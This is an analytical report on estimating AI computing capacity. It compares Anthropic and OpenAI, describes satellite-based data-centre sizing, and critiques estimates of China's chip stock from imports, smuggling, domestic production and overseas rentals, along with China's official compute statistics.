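Anthropic has not published its computing capacity. The main evidence is a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, or about 75% of OpenAI's power. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI.

Bias in OpenAI's memo would not explain the gap. taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI was promoting its lead in compute to investors, which gave it a reason to understate Anthropic's power. If it did, the true share was above 75%, even further from 42%.

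Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, since the bill covers twelve months whereas the memo describes the situation at the end. Epoch AI's data on individual sites support this explanation. Amazon's campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, had no running chips in early May 2025, about 300,000 H100e in late June and 470,000 in late December. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had reached about 210,000 H100e by June. Together the two sites account for more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic. However, OpenAI was also growing fast, so late growth explains the gap only if Anthropic's came later than OpenAI's.

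Anthropic may also have paid less for the same compute, because much of its fleet is Amazon's and Google's custom chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's. A third possibility is that Anthropic's share of the power slightly overstates its share of the compute, because its chips do less work per megawatt. On Epoch AI's numbers, Anthropic's mix of chips gives about 865 H100e per MW, only 3% less than OpenAI's mix, which gives about 890.

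The last explanation is that the memo and the reported bill count different things, but correcting for one known difference would make the puzzle worse. Anthropic pays for the chips that cloud companies use to serve its models to their own customers, while OpenAI did not pay for Microsoft's. Without those chips, Anthropic's bill would fall below 42% of OpenAI's.

If Anthropic had paid the same prices as OpenAI and grown at the same times, its bill would imply about 690,000 H100e, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The two Amazon sites alone held about 680,000, and Anthropic also rented many Nvidia and Google chips. The lower estimate is therefore hard to believe unless Anthropic shared those sites with other customers. Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was the only or main user in Indiana, and thinks the same is likely but less certain in Mississippi.

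Epoch AI's estimate of 1.19 million H100e therefore relies mainly on the memo, with a wide range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. The share of Trainium2 chips matters much less, since raising it from 20% to 80% of Anthropic's power would lower the estimate only from 1.3 to 1.11 million.

### Satellite images and permits

When a company publishes nothing, analysts can estimate a data centre's capacity from its cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling has to match the power. Analysts count the cooling towers, chillers and fans in satellite images and calculate how much heat they can remove. From this they estimate the building's power, then divide by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. They can check the result against permits and utility announcements.

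The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines how well satellite images show growth at two sites. Its author had contributed to Epoch AI's data-centre project, so the study is not a fully independent test of Epoch AI's method.

At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the cooling equipment implied a capacity of roughly 200 to 500 MW, a wide range that included the published figure of 300 MW. The substations allowed a more precise estimate. The local utility had said that a new substation would supply 150 MW. Images showed another of about the same size, which suggested a further 150 MW, and the utility later announced that amount.

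Permits set out what a company may build, which can be more or less than what it has built, so they would have misled an analyst at the same site. The permits offered to xAI in 2024 covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in April 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines and obtained a permit for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12.

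The other site, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, shows why analysts check company announcements. The builder, Khazna, announced a 100 MW data centre in October 2024 and said it would be running by the third quarter of 2025. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and later images show the visible steel only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the same April announcement moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, so anyone relying on the original date would have counted the site more than a year too early.

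The federation's study also describes what images cannot show. Chips and some chillers are indoors. Analysts can count fans but not measure their speed, so they estimate the cooling system's capacity rather than the power in use on a given day. Some Amazon designs have no clearly visible cooling equipment, some sites get their power from distant plants, and a nearby substation may serve other buildings. Small data centres can look like ordinary offices or warehouses, and even very large ones are hard to find without knowing roughly where to look. Images are better for following construction than for tracking what happens once a site is running.

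### How the assumed chip changes the answer at Horinger

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies these methods to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Analysts judged in June 2025 that the first building was running, because its structure was complete and some of its cooling fans had left coloured traces in the image, a sign that the blades were moving. In March 2026, water vapour rose from that building's cooling towers. Another building had towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it until May. Epoch AI added a third building in August. It left out one zone of the campus because the cooling there was too small for AI work.

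These decisions raised the estimated capacity from 42 MW to 87 MW and then to 170 MW. They provide reasonable evidence of which buildings were running, but no evidence of which chips were inside. Epoch AI inferred that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, based on company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei. If so, 170 MW corresponds to 81,000 H100 equivalents, or about 480 per MW.

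According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Memphis, has 1,246 MW of IT power and about 1,475,000 H100e, or nearly 1,200 H100e per MW. If Horinger had the same chips, its 170 MW would give about 200,000 H100e, two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for the site. An analyst who wrongly assumed that it did would make this error even if they measured the power perfectly.

Newer chips do not always provide more H100-equivalents (H100e) per megawatt (MW). Epoch AI expects another building at Horinger to open in early 2028 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. It projects that the building will add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100e, or about 275 per MW, because H100e measures only rated speed.

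The estimate also assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, a figure reported for the wider Horinger development area. If the racks in these buildings were full, the same calculation would give about 107,000 H100e.

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% as much compute as Colossus 2. Epoch's later figure for Colossus 2 lowers this to 5.5%. Comparing power alone would give 14%. Horinger is a single site, so none of these ratios measures the gap between China's total compute and the United States' total.

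### Totals and growth in late 2026

At the end of November, Epoch AI's data-centre list covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Using facility power in place of IT power would raise an estimate of the number of chips by 30%. Data centres typically draw only 60–80% of their capacity on average, because of idle time and maintenance, so an estimate based on their electricity consumption would understate the number of chips installed. In early 2026, Epoch AI said that the list covered less than half of the world's AI compute.

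The compute at the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that total AI compute grew more slowly, 2.6-fold in a year. Over the same period, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to an index that includes memory and the connections between chips. An analyst who used H100 equivalents (H100e) to judge how many agents companies could run would therefore have missed much of the increase.

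The newest figures for individual developers are in dollars. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

These growth rates do not convert directly into numbers of chips, because prices have changed. Google agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e from SpaceX from October 2026 for $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100e per hour. Epoch AI had assumed an hourly price of about $1.34 per H100e for the chips Meta rented at the end of 2025. Anthropic's spending of close to $40 billion a year would rent 3.4 million H100e at the lower price or 1.0 million at the higher one.

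The lower total is too low, since New Carlisle and Colossus 1 alone hold about 1.1 million. The upper total assumes that Anthropic still pays 2025 prices for everything, although its SpaceX agreement costs $1.25 billion a month. To narrow the range, outsiders would need the prices in Anthropic's contracts or a power figure like the one OpenAI published for 2025.

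## Counting China's compute

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). In *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (ChinaTalk, April 2026), Aqib Zakaria concluded that China had access to about an eighth. Zakaria took many of his figures from Epoch AI, so the two sources hardly disagree about sales and differ mainly in what they count. Epoch AI's figure excludes chips smuggled into China and chips abroad that Chinese companies rent, and the evidence is weakest for these two groups.

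### The supply-side count

Zakaria divided China's chips into four groups and estimated each one separately.

| Group | H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

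Legal imports are the easiest to count. After the United States restricted exports in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, first the A800 and H800 and later the H20, so its revenue from these models gives a fairly good estimate of how many went to China. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the controls. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100e because of their low rated speed. This figure understates their usefulness for serving models, which benefits from their fast memory.

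Huawei accounts for about 701,000 H100e of the domestic total. Nine smaller companies made the other 204,000, led by Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, with 70,500. The figures for several of these companies stop in mid-2025, and ChinaTalk leaves out a few makers that publish no specifications, so this part of the count may be slightly low.

Zakaria used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate rented chips. He gave each known data centre a range; the largest unknown was a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. He then multiplied the result by a factor for unreported rentals. He calls this estimate "the mother of all uncertainties".

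### What the range assumes

The low ends of the four groups' ranges add up to 1.75 million H100e and the high ends to 4.82 million, almost exactly matching the published range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. But adding end points gives a 90% range for the total only if all four estimates are wrong in the same direction and to the same degree. If the errors were independent, the chance that all four true values lay above their ranges would be 5% to the fourth power, or 1 in 160,000.

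Unrelated errors partly cancel, because the estimate for one group is often too high when the estimate for another is too low. The usual way to combine such errors is to square the distance from each estimate to the end of its range, add the squares and take the square root. The distances to the top of the ranges are 110,000, 893,000, 196,000 and 774,000 H100e, which combine to about 1.2 million. The distances to the bottom combine to about 0.6 million. The total would then be between roughly 2.2 and 4.0 million H100e.

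The smuggling range has the same problem. Zakaria's figures range from 17,500 to 780,000 for 2024 and from 176,000 to 565,000 for 2025. Adding the two low figures together and the two high figures together gives exactly the range in the table.

Some of the errors are probably related, though. If journalists discover only a small part of the smuggling and renting, the estimates for both are too low. Other errors offset each other. Suppose an analyst believes that 50,000 chips left a Malaysian data centre for China, when they are still in the data centre and a Chinese company is renting them. The smuggling estimate is then too high and the rental estimate too low, but the total is right.

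If the four separate ranges are sound, the narrower combined range is therefore too narrow and the published one too wide. Whether they are sound matters more than how they are added, because two of them come from simulations whose inputs are largely judgement.

### The demand-side count

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino starts from the work that Chinese AI systems do. He and Zakaria worked separately and compared results only after finishing.

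Corvino first estimates that 237,000 H100e would have to run around the clock to serve everyone who uses Chinese AI. The largest category is business use, at about 50,000. He starts from OpenAI's report that around 200 organisations had each used more than 1 trillion tokens and around 9,000 had used more than 10 billion. If one H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, these customers need at least 41,000 H100e. He then adds a guess for other American companies and assumes that China uses about 40% as much as the United States. He would not be surprised by any figure for business use from 20,000 to 70,000.

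Chips that serve users are idle some of the time, because demand drops at night and companies keep spare capacity for busy periods. Corvino assumes that 55% of them are in use at any moment, so he divides 237,000 by 0.55 to get an installed base of about 431,000 chips.

Training needs a different calculation because it comes in bursts. Corvino multiplies the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 by 1.5, because he thinks Chinese companies have reasons to understate their compute. He then estimates how many training runs of various sizes are carried out by large and small developers, and reaches a total of 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training chips run for four months of the year at 80% utilisation, each provides 2,336 hours, so the total requires about 128,000 chips.

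Together the two groups make about 558,000 H100e. Corvino calls this the minimum that China could have, and divides it by the share of the whole fleet that he thinks is in use:

558,000 ÷ 20% ≈ 2.8 million H100e

He considers 10% to 30% plausible for the last step, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The 20% comes from conversations and from figures other analysts use. Unlike the number of users, it is not based on any Chinese data.

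### Counting idle chips twice

Corvino defines fleet use as the share of all chips China has ever bought that are running at a given moment. Chips in transit, chips in reserve and training chips between runs count as unused. But the 558,000 already includes many idle chips. Of the 431,000 that serve users, only 237,000 are running, and the training chips are idle for eight months of the year.

Suppose a company owns 100 chips and 20 of them are in use. Its fleet use is 20%, so dividing the 20 chips by 20% gives 100. If an analyst first divides the 20 by 55% to allow for idle chips, she gets 36. Dividing that by 20% gives 182, which is too high because she has allowed for some of the idle chips twice.

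Corvino's own inputs allow the same correction. The 298 million hours of training would keep about 34,000 H100e busy for a year (8,760 hours). Adding the 237,000 that serve users gives 271,000, and dividing by fleet use of 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published total. Fleet use between 10% and 30% gives a range of 0.9 to 2.7 million. These totals are recalculations, not figures ChinaTalk has published.

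The 20% could instead mean the share of China's chips that companies have put into service, whether or not those chips are busy. Dividing the 558,000 by 20% would then be correct, but it would mean that four-fifths of China's chips were in boxes, in transit or in reserve. Epoch AI's assumed delays between sale and operation imply that 60–80% of the world's chips were in service at the end of 2025. At those shares, 558,000 chips in service would imply a total stock of 0.7 to 0.9 million. This is less than the roughly 1.4 million H100e that Zakaria counts in legal imports and domestic chips alone, so Corvino has probably missed some of the work that China's chips do.

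A reader of ChinaTalk argued that the count was too low, citing an official claim that China processes 140 trillion tokens a day and calculating that this would require 7.3 million H100e. The calculation is correct if each H100e handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, as Corvino assumes for business use. But 7.3 million H100e running continuously is well above the top of Zakaria's range. Either the official total counts tokens differently, or each chip handles far more of them than Corvino assumes. The second explanation is plausible because small models need much less computation per token than large ones. If it is right, Corvino's estimate for business use is too high, though his total may still be too low.

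### What the agreement is worth

ChinaTalk describes the two results as nearly identical, and Corvino adds that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. Even without the double counting, the match would be weak evidence, because he had no better reason to choose 20% for fleet use than 15%, which would have given a total of 3.7 million, or 25%, which would have given 2.2 million.

The totals also cover different chips. Zakaria's 2.8 million H100e includes about 1 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, while Corvino's fleet-use figure covers chips that China has bought. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's count falls to 1.8 million, compared with 1.4 million for the corrected demand-side count.

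Even this comparison is imperfect, because some of the work Corvino counts runs on rented chips. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If a third of all the work ran abroad, the corrected demand-side method would give only 0.9 million H100e for the chips China had bought.

The two counts are compatible, since the supply-side total of 1.8 million lies within the corrected demand-side range of 0.9 to 2.7 million. But this range is wide enough to fit a total of 1 million or 2.5 million too, so the agreement gives no reason to trust that total more than the supply-side evidence alone justifies. That evidence is good for legal imports and domestic chips, and the remaining disagreement is therefore mostly about smuggling and renting.

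### Estimating smuggled chips

Smugglers do not report their sales, so researchers have to estimate the total from cases that prosecutors and journalists uncover. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) makes two such estimates, one starting with chips that disappeared from legitimate sales channels (diversion) and the other with the market for banned chips inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

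To estimate how many chips were diverted to China, Epoch AI collected cases from 2024 and 2025 that involve about 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, Bloomberg has reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had far fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Many of the allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may not have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the servers in the Supermicro case reached China, along with between zero and 50,000 of the Megaspeed chips.

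In a rough version of the calculation, taking the middle of both ranges and adding the smaller cases gives about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate, which lowers this to 150,000. It then assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about a quarter of all diversion, so the total is around four times as large, or 600,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

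Most of that range comes from the assumed detection rate, which Epoch AI varies from 10% to 80%. Dividing the same 150,000 by 80% gives 190,000, and by 10% gives 1.5 million. A note in the report gives the highest rate as 60% instead, which would raise the lower figure to 250,000.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI based its estimate partly on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other kinds of smuggling, because catching a regular offender can also expose earlier deals. This is a reasonable argument for adjusting the rate upward, but it gives little indication of how far.

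Open records show very little of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched six months of Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it identified 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million. The Supermicro case alone involved nearly 200 times that value. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, so they are useful only as a documented minimum.

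### The market inside China

The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI follows an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. For 2024, both assume between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to between 20 and 200 sellers because journalists published fewer counts that year. It also raises the upper limit on each seller's volume for the months when the United States had banned the H20.

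The result depends heavily on how much sellers' volumes rise and fall together. CNAS draws one average volume and applies it to every seller, so with 75 sellers the total ranges from 15,000 to 900,000 chips a year. If each seller's volume varied independently, high and low volumes would largely cancel out and the total would hardly change between runs. Epoch AI considers the first range unrealistically wide and the second unrealistically narrow. Its model combines variation shared by all sellers with variation specific to each.

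Some buyers may get chips without using these sellers. Epoch AI assumes the sellers handle about 82% of smuggled chips and scales up the total accordingly. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Why averaging narrows the range

Epoch AI combines the two methods by drawing one value from each and averaging them, with more weight on diversion. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100e and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top of this range is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with 9 times for diversion alone and 10 times for resale alone.

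The narrowing comes from treating the two errors as unrelated. Suppose each method gave only two equally likely answers, 200,000 and 1.4 million. In half of the simulation runs, one method would give the low answer and the other the high one, and their average would be 800,000. That would make 800,000 the most likely result, although neither method can give that answer.

A *mixture* treats the two estimates as alternatives. In each run, the computer picks one method at random and uses its estimate unchanged, so in the example the result is always either 200,000 or 1.4 million. The mixture keeps the full disagreement between the methods and the uncertainty within each.

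| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion cases | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale market | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Average of the draws | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Mixture (recalculation) | about 590,000 | 190,000–1.9 million |

The last row is an approximation that gives diversion a weight of 60% and assumes both distributions are lognormal (the logarithm of the number of chips follows a bell curve). Under the same assumptions, averaging the draws gives a median of about 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.5 million. This is close to Epoch AI's result, so the approximation is probably good enough. Weighting the two methods equally would hardly change the mixture's range.

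Averaging also raises the median, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and a very high draw from either one makes the average high. The averaged median of 660,000 is therefore closer to the resale figure than to the diversion figure, even though diversion has more weight. Epoch AI points out both the higher median and the narrowing.

The two methods are only partly independent, which weakens the case for averaging their estimates. Several cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may have come from the Supermicro case. Both methods also depend on how much of the trade journalists and prosecutors detect. If they miss much of it, both estimates are too low, and averaging them does not correct the error.

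The choice between averaging the draws and using the mixture makes little difference to the most likely size of the trade, but it matters more for the extremes. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that more than 300,000 H100e reached China. In the approximation above, the chance that the true figure is lower is about 6% with the averaged draws and about 16% with the mixture. The mixture's wider range better describes what outsiders know, because the detection rate remains a guess.

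### Three estimates of smuggling

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper from June 2025, concluded that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine US controls significantly. Both later estimates draw on its estimate for 2024. Zakaria used it directly and added a simulation for 2025, while Epoch AI borrowed parts of CNAS's model of the Chinese market. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

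Epoch AI converted the results to the same units:

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | from CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips in 2025 | not covered | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e in 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e in 2025 | not covered | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

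The estimates differ less in number of chips than in computing power. Over the two years, Epoch AI's total is 23% higher than the other two combined in chips, and 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100e. Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were the newer, faster B200s. It cites the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times, which described the B200 as the most popular and most available model on the Chinese market.

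ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 is also too high on CNAS's assumptions. Zakaria counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, but CNAS assumed about a third of them were A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's rated speed. Converting them properly would lower his total for the two years from 452,000 to about 415,000, and his count of all Chinese compute by little more than 1%.

A single new case can change these estimates more than that. Zakaria's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before prosecutors brought the Supermicro charges. Adding the case raised it by 30%, to 312,000.

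Trade statistics provide a check that does not depend on catching smugglers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap is equivalent to about 180,000 H100e. Differences in how the two countries classify goods could account for part of the gap, and some of the chips may be ones that prosecutors have already identified. But the gap covers only one country, so it supports a total of at least hundreds of thousands of smuggled H100e, though it cannot show whether that total is 300,000 or 1.5 million.

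### Chips that Chinese companies rent

US law restricts the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but they can generally rent the same chips legally through a cloud service in another country. The Carnegie Endowment cites a December 2025 deal in which Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which count as about 38,000 H100e. Chinese customers have also reserved much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia, on contracts of five to seven years.

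The compute that China rents is harder to estimate than the compute it smuggles, because cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Zakaria asked the four largest American providers, and none would tell him. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) therefore gives a lower and an upper bound, as in partial identification. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from rentals that journalists and companies have reported.

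The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. King removes sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which leaves about 16 million. Removing the chips that American frontier developers use leaves about 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller owners lowers this to about 9 million. China could rent all 9 million only if nobody else rented any, and other customers plainly do. The figure is useful because it shows how little public sales data can rule out.

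Neither bound is completely firm. Some reported deals concern capacity that may not have been running yet, so the amount in use could be below 670,000. Zakaria's range, which begins at 600,000, allows for this. King thinks the true figure is likely to be around 670,000, the lower bound, if the reports are accurate. That would be right only if journalists had found almost every rental. If they had found a quarter, the rate Epoch AI assumes for smuggling, the total would be 2.7 million. Renters have less reason to hide than smugglers do, so the reported share is probably higher than a quarter, though it is very unlikely to be 100%.

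Zakaria's estimate of about 1 million H100e lies between these possibilities and rests only on the assumption that a moderate amount has gone unreported. If rules required cloud companies to identify their customers, analysts could replace the estimate with a count.

Analysts also disagree about how useful the rented chips are. Zakaria writes that communication delays probably prevent Chinese developers from using distant data centres for large training runs. A reader replied that distance does little to hinder training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance support the reader. Most of the data exchanged in a training run moves between chips in the same data centre, so the distance to the engineers matters little. Analysts should therefore include rented chips when they estimate what Chinese companies could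 train.

### Why China's share is 5% in one source and an eighth in another

Adding the same groups of chips in order makes the two figures compatible. The table uses ChinaTalk's estimates for China and Epoch AI's world total of 20 million H100e.

| Chips counted as Chinese | H100e | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Plus chips from other Chinese makers | 1.36 million | 6.8% |
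| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.0% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14.1% |

The first row covers the same groups as Epoch AI's 5%. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's AI chips to China because it has found no evidence of large sales elsewhere. It has since added its smuggling estimate to the same dataset, but hides that series by default. ChinaTalk's figure of an eighth includes all four groups, but its own numbers give a share of 14%, closer to a seventh.

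The world total is also slightly too low, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It omits the 204,000 H100e from smaller Chinese makers. The table adds these to the world total from the second row on, which lowers the final share by 0.1 percentage points.

Rented chips create a bigger problem for comparisons between countries. An H100 that an American company owns in Malaysia and rents to ByteDance counts as American by ownership, Chinese by access and Malaysian by location. Adding America's share by ownership to China's share by access would count the chip twice.

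Epoch AI's October 2026 study of customs records found that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The Chinese share is close to the 9% in the third row, which also covers only chips inside China. As the Malaysian figures suggest, customs records can include smuggled chips that Nvidia's accounts do not assign to China, so one would expect a share above 5%.

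*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that China had 15% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers in its dataset. This older figure does not support ChinaTalk's 14%, because it covers large systems located in China, while ChinaTalk's figure is that high only because it includes chips in other countries. According to the study, a system's location does not show who uses it.

The 5% figure can be used to judge how well export controls limit legal purchases, but an estimate of what Chinese developers could train also needs to include smuggled and rented chips, which makes it much less certain. With King's lower bound for rentals, the share by access is about 12%. With the upper bound, it is more than half. Nobody believes the share is that high, but only the cloud companies have the records to work out how much lower it is.

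All of these figures also need a date, because the amount of compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grows 2.6-fold during 2026, as Epoch AI found for a recent twelve-month period, it will end the year at about 52 million H100e. Dividing ChinaTalk's 2.8 million by that total would give 5%, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of China's share by ownership, but only because the 2.8 million and the 52 million are for dates a year apart.

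China's stock is growing too, though domestic production will not keep up with Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. King projects that Chinese companies will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States that year. Neither projection covers the compute that Chinese companies can rent.

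## Inferring the size of state programmes

The number of chips in a country limits how much compute its government can use there, but does not show how much it does use. A *state programme* is AI development or use that a government runs, funds or directs, openly or in secret. Governments announce some programmes and publish figures for them. Agencies also use commercial models for classified work, and outsiders may know about the contract but not what the model does. Other projects are entirely secret, so outsiders do not know there is anything to measure.

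| | Main evidence | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Open programme | Official statistics, budgets, procurement notices | Totals include private compute and unbuilt plans, while procurement notices cover only part of the buying |
| Classified use of commercial models | Contract announcements, company statements | Spending ceilings overstate use, and unpublished contracts are missing |
| Secret project | Leaks, sometimes satellite images | The project looks like zero until someone finds it, and a leak may then exaggerate its progress |

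### China's official total

A Chinese government speech of March 2026 put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590 exaFLOP per second (EFLOPS) at the end of 2025. One EFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second. A ChinaTalk reader linked to the speech on the website of the National Data Administration, a government agency, where it is dated 23 March. Liu Liehong, the agency's head, addressed the China Development Forum that day, according to Trivium China's *Liu Liehong talks up China's AI surge* (2026). A vice minister of industry had already given the figure at a press conference in January, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026).

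The H100's rated speed is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. The official total therefore equals 1.6 million H100e if it counts 16-bit operations and 0.8 million if it counts 8-bit ones. The agency's annual report describes the capacity as 16-bit, according to *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026), so the 1.6 million figure applies.

ChinaTalk's supply-side count is 1.36 million H100e for legal imports and Chinese-made chips, or 1.82 million with smuggled chips. The official total lies between the two. This lends some support to the rough size of ChinaTalk's count, but it doesn't show whether the government counts smuggled chips.

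The *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) explains how CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, built such totals. For its global figure, CAICT multiplied each year's shipments of AI servers by their average speed and added up the results for the last six years. A total built this way includes servers in storage and old servers that have stopped working. It also includes every private company's machines, so it measures the country's computing power, not the state's. CAICT put China's computing power of all kinds in 2021 at 140 EFLOPS when it counted infrastructure, but 202 EFLOPS when it counted servers shipped.

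### A change of units that looks like growth

According to ministry figures in China Daily, China had 90 EFLOPS of AI computing at the end of 2024. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives 788 EFLOPS for June 2025. Together, these figures would mean nearly ninefold growth in six months.

A change of number format is a much more likely explanation. In 2022 CAICT converted its AI totals to 32-bit numbers, for which AI chips have a far lower rated speed, whereas Tao's figure is for 16-bit numbers. A government target also suggests that the units changed. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) aimed for 300 EFLOPS by 2025, with AI making up 35%, or 105 EFLOPS. If the units were the same, the 1,590 EFLOPS that officials later announced would be 15 times the AI target.

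The later figures are more consistent with each other. *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports annual growth of 177% to June 2026, which implies 789 EFLOPS a year earlier, almost exactly Tao's number.

| Date | Official total (EFLOPS) | H100e, if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million |
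| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

The last figure comes from Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году*. It implies that China added about 1 million H100e in nine months, more than the 904,000 that ChinaTalk estimates Chinese chip makers had supplied in total by the end of 2025. Higher domestic production and new imports could explain this, or the ministry may have started counting sites it used to miss.

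Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by the research company IDC and the server maker Inspur that implies 1,371 EFLOPS for 2025, 14% below the official figure. IDC's earlier projection for the same year, which Tao cites, was 1,037 EFLOPS.

Comparisons with supercomputers can be wrong by much more. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares the March total with China's computing power on the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers. The ranking uses a more demanding number format. The article puts the March total at only 120 to 230 EFLOPS in that format, so the difference in format accounts for a factor of 8 to 16. Much of the remaining gap arises because the ranking covers individual supercomputers and China has stopped submitting its best ones. The Top500 is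 therefore a poor guide to Chinese state computing and understates it.

### How much of the total the state controls

China's government has a platform for monitoring computing centres and sending work to them. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) put the capacity the platform could monitor in December 2025 at 857 EFLOPS, or 54% of the national total. By the end of March 2026, the connected capacity was 1,370 EFLOPS, or 73% (CGTN, 2026). The connected capacity grew by 60% in three months while the national total grew by 18%, so much of the increase came from connecting existing sites. An analyst who used the platform's capacity to measure national growth would have greatly overestimated it.

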